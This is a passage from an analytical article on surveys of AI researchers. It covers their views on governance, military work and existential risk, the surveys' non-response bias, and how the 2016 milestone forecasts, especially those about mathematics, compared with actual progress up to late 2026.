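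These answers concern a hypothetical case, respondents risked nothing by giving them, and nobody has checked them against what the same people later did. The last option also combines resigning with threatening to resign, and a person can threaten to resign and then stay. The 31% is therefore a better measure of how strongly researchers objected than of how many would leave.

Project Maven, a US Department of Defense program that used computer vision in military operations, provides some evidence of real behaviour. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's involvement, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In the survey, 59% of researchers supported that decision and 9% opposed it. The episode shows that researchers and engineers do take the less drastic actions on the list, sometimes successfully, but it is little evidence of how many would give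 up a job.

Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review. This meant a strong norm of discussing the ethics of publishing any work that might do harm. The discussion would last at least an hour, include the senior authors, and carry a real possibility of withholding something. The question offered no neutral answer, which may have led some undecided people to agree. In 2020 NeurIPS took a step in this direction by requiring impact statements and rejecting four papers on ethical grounds.

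Most researchers wanted authors to explain their methods but did not insist that they always share everything needed to reproduce a result. While 84% said that authors must share a high-level description of their methods every time, only 22% said the same of the trained model. The percentages for code and training data fell between these, closer to that for the trained model. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly on this.

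### Newer surveys

No later survey has repeated the 2019 questions on trust and weapons, so how those attitudes have changed is unknown. Researchers rated their trust in OpenAI and DeepMind before either had a widely used chatbot.

The largest newer study is a University College London survey, which collected 4,260 usable answers in June and July 2024. The team published a first report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), and a fuller analysis in 2026. The team invited researchers who had recently written AI preprints, a wider group than the conference authors in the earlier surveys. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but only about 4% of invitations led to usable answers.

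O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of these researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey. Only 9% of the researchers thought the risks were greater. When asked for their biggest worry, about 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%).

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title question with "our survey suggests not". This conclusion is stronger than the data support, because a person can think extinction has a 5% or 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The answers were also spread over about 50 categories, none with more than 11%. Adding the related categories of "alignment and control" (4%) and "disempowerment" (1%) to existential threat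 gives a total of about 8%, or slightly less if some answers fell into more than one category.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey had similar results. Of 11 possible scenarios, respondents most often considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern (86%), followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79%). The two surveys are compatible because many researchers give extinction a probability that most people would find alarming, but few name it as their main worry. Both are also consistent with a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. In that study, 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

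The London survey's governance questions were similar to those from 2019 but not the same. Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts. Only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images. A majority thought the technology industry had too large a role in setting research priorities, which is consistent with the modest trust in companies in 2019. Respondents were much less keen on government funding for military AI than for healthcare and education. Most wanted advanced models to be open source. This does not show that researchers have become more open since 2019, because "should be open-source" is a weaker demand than "must be shared every time", and the team did not define "open source".

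Evidence on regulation is mixed. O'Donovan and colleagues report that a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts found that they, like the public, wanted more regulation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed about 250 AI researchers on how to handle AI that might have experiences of its own. On a scale from −2 to 2, they were neutral about governments passing regulation now (−0.09) but in favour of developers adopting safeguards now (0.79). The public supported such safeguards more strongly (1.43). Researchers may be more willing to accept regulation of harms they can already see, because AI experience is an unusual and speculative topic.

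## Whether the answers represent the field and whether the forecasts came true

Only 15% to 21% of the people invited to these surveys responded. A median answer represents the field only if conference authors think like other AI researchers, the authors who responded think like those who didn't, and the respondents who were shown each question resemble the other respondents.

A 2017 survey by Toby Walsh provides some evidence that conference authors are typical, at least on dates. Walsh asked AI experts and roboticists an almost identical question about high-level machine intelligence. Their median dates for a 50% chance were 2061 and 2065, close to the median of 2057 among Grace and colleagues' respondents. Walsh's respondents also chose whether to take part, so the agreement doesn't rule out a bias common to both surveys.

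### How non-respondents differed

Grace and colleagues checked for non-response bias in the 2016 survey by collecting public information about their respondents and about 399 randomly chosen authors who had not answered. The p-value in the last column is the probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average citations | 2,741 | 4,528 | 0.01 |
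| Average years since starting a PhD | 8.6 | 11.1 | 0.00006 |
| Women | 5% | 10% | 0.02 |
| Undergraduate degree from Asia | 31% | 34% | 0.28 |
| Undergraduate degree from North America | 25% | 22% | 0.31 |

The paper describes the differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin as small, but that is true only of country of origin. Non-respondents had 65% more citations on average and 29% more years in the field, and the share of women among them was nearly twice as high. (The comparison covers 406 respondents, although the paper reports only 352 responses, and it does not explain the difference.)

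These differences probably had little effect on the forecast dates, since neither citations nor seniority significantly predicted the dates in the 2016 regression. Non-respondents were about a quarter of a standard deviation ahead of respondents in both seniority and citations (on a log scale). Even if the true effect of either were at the edge of the regression's 95% range, a rough estimate from the published figures is that including the non-respondents would change the expected 45-year wait by less than a tenth, or under five years. These results apply only to the forecast dates, not to opinions on risk or governance.

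Zhang and colleagues found no "concerning levels" of bias in the 2019 survey, although respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of productivity and citations) than non-respondents and were more likely to work in academia. The shortage of industry researchers could affect the forecasts, since these researchers are more likely to know what companies have built but not released.

In 2023, women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People with Asian undergraduate degrees responded at 84% of the overall rate. They expected high-level machine intelligence earlier and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Grace infers that an unbiased sample would predict earlier and riskier AI. That inference is reasonable for place of study, but public profiles do not record what people think about AI, so they cannot show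 whether those opinions affected who responded.

### Whether people's opinions affected who answered

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which could make the forecast dates too early. In the October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace responds to unnamed critics who say that people worried about AI are more likely to answer, which would inflate the risk figures. Both biases could be present, since a person can expect powerful AI soon and also fear it.

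Grace points out that the 2023 invitation did not mention risk and described the topic as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. If the questions about extinction had put sceptics off, more people should have left when they reached those questions.

This is good evidence that few sceptics left partway through, but weaker evidence about people who never opened the survey. The invitation showed who was running it and linked to earlier surveys, and people who think speculating about the future is pointless could have declined because of the topic alone. In 2022 Grace tried several combinations of logos and affiliations and saw no systematic effect on response rates, but this was not a careful experiment because other parts of the invitation varied too.

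The completion rate also applies only to the 2023 survey. In the 2019 survey, so many respondents skipped the forecasting questions that the main forecasts come from only 11% of the people invited.

The median respondent put the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%, and people with a strong prior concern about AI risk did not produce that median. Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had the same median. Only about 10% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest.

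A mild response bias could still have affected the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, and 42% gave it less. If researchers who would give at least 5% were 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others (for example, 17.4% compared with 12.6%), the two groups would be equally large among everyone invited. Any stronger bias would put the true median below 5%. The answers from people who had thought little about the subject don't rule this out, because those people also chose whether to respond.

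The large minority who gave high probabilities is much harder to attribute to response bias. In the same survey, 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10%. For the true share to be only 20%, these people would have to be almost two and a half times as likely to respond as everyone else. Grace suggests estimating the bias more directly by paying some of the people invited much more than the usual $50.

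Grace also answers the complaint that only a fraction of respondents answered each question. The survey assigned most questions at random to between 5% and 50% of respondents, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Random assignment prevents bias from this source, but smaller groups give less precise results. The margin of error on a percentage is about 4 points for the 655 people who answered the 2023 question about extinction within 100 years, and about 20 points for the 24 people who forecast success at the video game StarCraft in 2016.

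Another criticism is that the organisers might want results that please their funders. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the organisers have little incentive to please anyone, and that much of it is used to pay respondents, to reduce bias. The 2016 survey's funders included the Open Philanthropy Project and the Future of Life Institute, which both support work on risks from advanced AI. Grace's reply makes deliberate distortion seem unlikely, but organisers and funders who share an outlook may agree on which questions are worth asking. AI Impacts publishes the questions, so readers can judge this for themselves.

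### Expertise in AI and skill at forecasting

Even a representative survey could produce poor forecasts, because building AI systems and predicting when others will build better ones are different skills. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts predicted outcomes less well than crude statistical extrapolation. They were more hopeful about AI because progress in many technologies, such as computer hardware and solar energy, has been very regular, and because combining many people's predictions usually gives a better forecast than picking one person's at random. But combining forecasts only cancels out errors that differ from person to person, so an error most researchers share, such as underestimating the same methods, would remain in the average.

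Milestone forecasts can be checked before human-level machine intelligence arrives, but they are only an indirect check on forecasts of human-level machine intelligence itself. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two kinds of forecast in 2019, so someone who was right about a milestone such as poker may still be wrong about when machines will be able to do everything else.

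The public record is also an imperfect check on the 2016 forecasts, which were about when milestones would be feasible, not when they would be publicly achieved. A public success shows that a milestone is feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that no leading lab has tried. This makes it easier to show that a forecast was too late than that it was too early.

### Results up to January 2022

Zhang and colleagues compared the number of milestones that the forecasts implied by January 1, 2022 with the number achieved.

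| Survey | Expected | 95% interval | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.92 | 1–7 | 2 |
| 2019 | 1.65 | 0–4 | 1 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the intervals are so wide that this is only a weak test. The count also judges the 2016 forecasts by what has been publicly achieved, a stricter standard than the one respondents had in mind.

AI reached only two milestones, fewer than expected, but it reached both early. Pluribus, a system from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top poker players in July 2019, about two years before the 2016 forecast date. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020. Respondents in 2016 had given this a 50% chance by late 2033, and respondents in 2019, asked five or six months before the announcement, still put it in 2024. Both groups expected AI to beat the best human players at Angry Birds before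 reaching any other milestone. The 2016 forecast date for this was mid-2020, but it had not happened by January 2022.

The Atari forecast was either five or almost fourteen years too late, depending on how the individual forecasts are combined. Averaging the curves, as Grace and colleagues did, gives 8.8 years from the 2016 survey, or early 2025. The median method gives the 2033 date.

### Six milestones in December 2026

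The forecasts in the next table also use averaged curves, and 28 to 45 people answered each question. The dates are counted from mid-2016.

| Milestone, as described in 2016 | Years to 50% | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 5.6 | Early 2022 | Not publicly achieved by January 2022 |
| Build any LEGO set from its pieces and instructions with a robot not specially designed for the job | 8.4 | Late 2024 | Not publicly achieved by January 2022 |
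| Write a high-school history essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | 9.6 | Early 2026 | Achieved early |
| Beat "the fastest human runners" in a 5 km race through city streets, using a bipedal robot | 11.8 | Early 2028 | Forecast date not yet reached |
| Perform "as well as the best human entrants" in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 | 2050 | Feasible by 2026 |
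| "Routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in today's top mathematics journals, "including generating the theorems to prove" | 43.4 | Late 2059 | Achieved by October 2026, except perhaps for generating the theorems |

Chatbots could write good high-school essays well before 2026. They compose new text, so software that searches for copied passages has little to find. The 2016 survey's description of the task does not mention detectors designed to recognise AI writing, which are a different test.

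The largest error was in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The company says a single AI agent produced almost all of them from one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). That satisfies the "autonomously" part of the milestone.

The number of results and their low cost suggest that the work is also routine. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. They very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced a result for about one in eleven. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues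 consider normal for frontier mathematics.

Mathematicians' reactions suggest that many of the results would meet the standard of top journals. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says one result had seemed "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique in the solutions to two very different problems and called the solutions "deeply creative". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do much more with them.

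The results also extend well beyond one company's release. According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. These include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on November 20 with the company's internal Claude models. That proof is weaker evidence of AI autonomy because a mathematician worked with the models.

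The requirement to generate the theorems is less clearly met, because the model worked on problems that people had posed. It may have had some choice in what to prove when it solved only a special case, but that is easier than finding a worthwhile question from scratch. The 2016 definition requires only that a leading lab could do this within a year if it tried, which now seems likely. Even if this takes several more years, the 2059 forecast will have been about three decades too late.

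The Putnam contest is easier than this research, since its problems have known solutions and are meant for undergraduates. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. A lab whose model solves problems that professional mathematicians have failed to solve could surely match the best Putnam entrants, about 24 years earlier than forecast. By 2019, respondents had moved the Putnam date 29 years earlier and the date for mathematical research 12 years earlier, even though they were asked about public achievement, which is harder.

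These outcomes are fairly strong evidence that researchers were too pessimistic about mental tasks, since poker, Atari, essays and mathematics all came early, with Angry Birds as an exception. The evidence that they were too optimistic about physical tasks is much weaker. Laundry folding had not been publicly achieved by its forecast date, but respondents had forecast when it would be feasible, and a well-funded lab might have managed it if it had tried. Zhang and colleagues' count ended before the LEGO date, and the date for the race is still more than a year away.

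### How later forecasters did

Later surveys moved the mathematics dates earlier, but by far too little. According to VentureBeat, the 2023 respondents expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 22 years and to solve a long-standing unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years (2050). In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for a similar question, according to Todd. Less than two years after that survey, Alpöge used Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

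The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did only somewhat better. Its median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Todd, a panelist, gave a 7% chance by December 2027, having expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

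The panel also underestimated progress in programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Todd reports a score of 53% at the end of 2025 but doesn't specify the difficulty level. Todd's own forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was higher than most but far too low.

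Todd's scoring is mixed on whether forecasting skill or knowledge of AI matters more. AI experts did better than superforecasters, which suggests knowledge of AI helped. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. But the comparison covers only 18 months, during which progress sped up. People who always expect rapid progress will look good in such a period, whether or not they are good forecasters. Forecasters also did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

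Other forecasters did not underestimate progress in the same way. In the AI Digest survey, people predicted at the start of 2025 how AI would progress that year. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

The scenario *AI 2027*, which describes a rapid path to superintelligence, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in February that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%.
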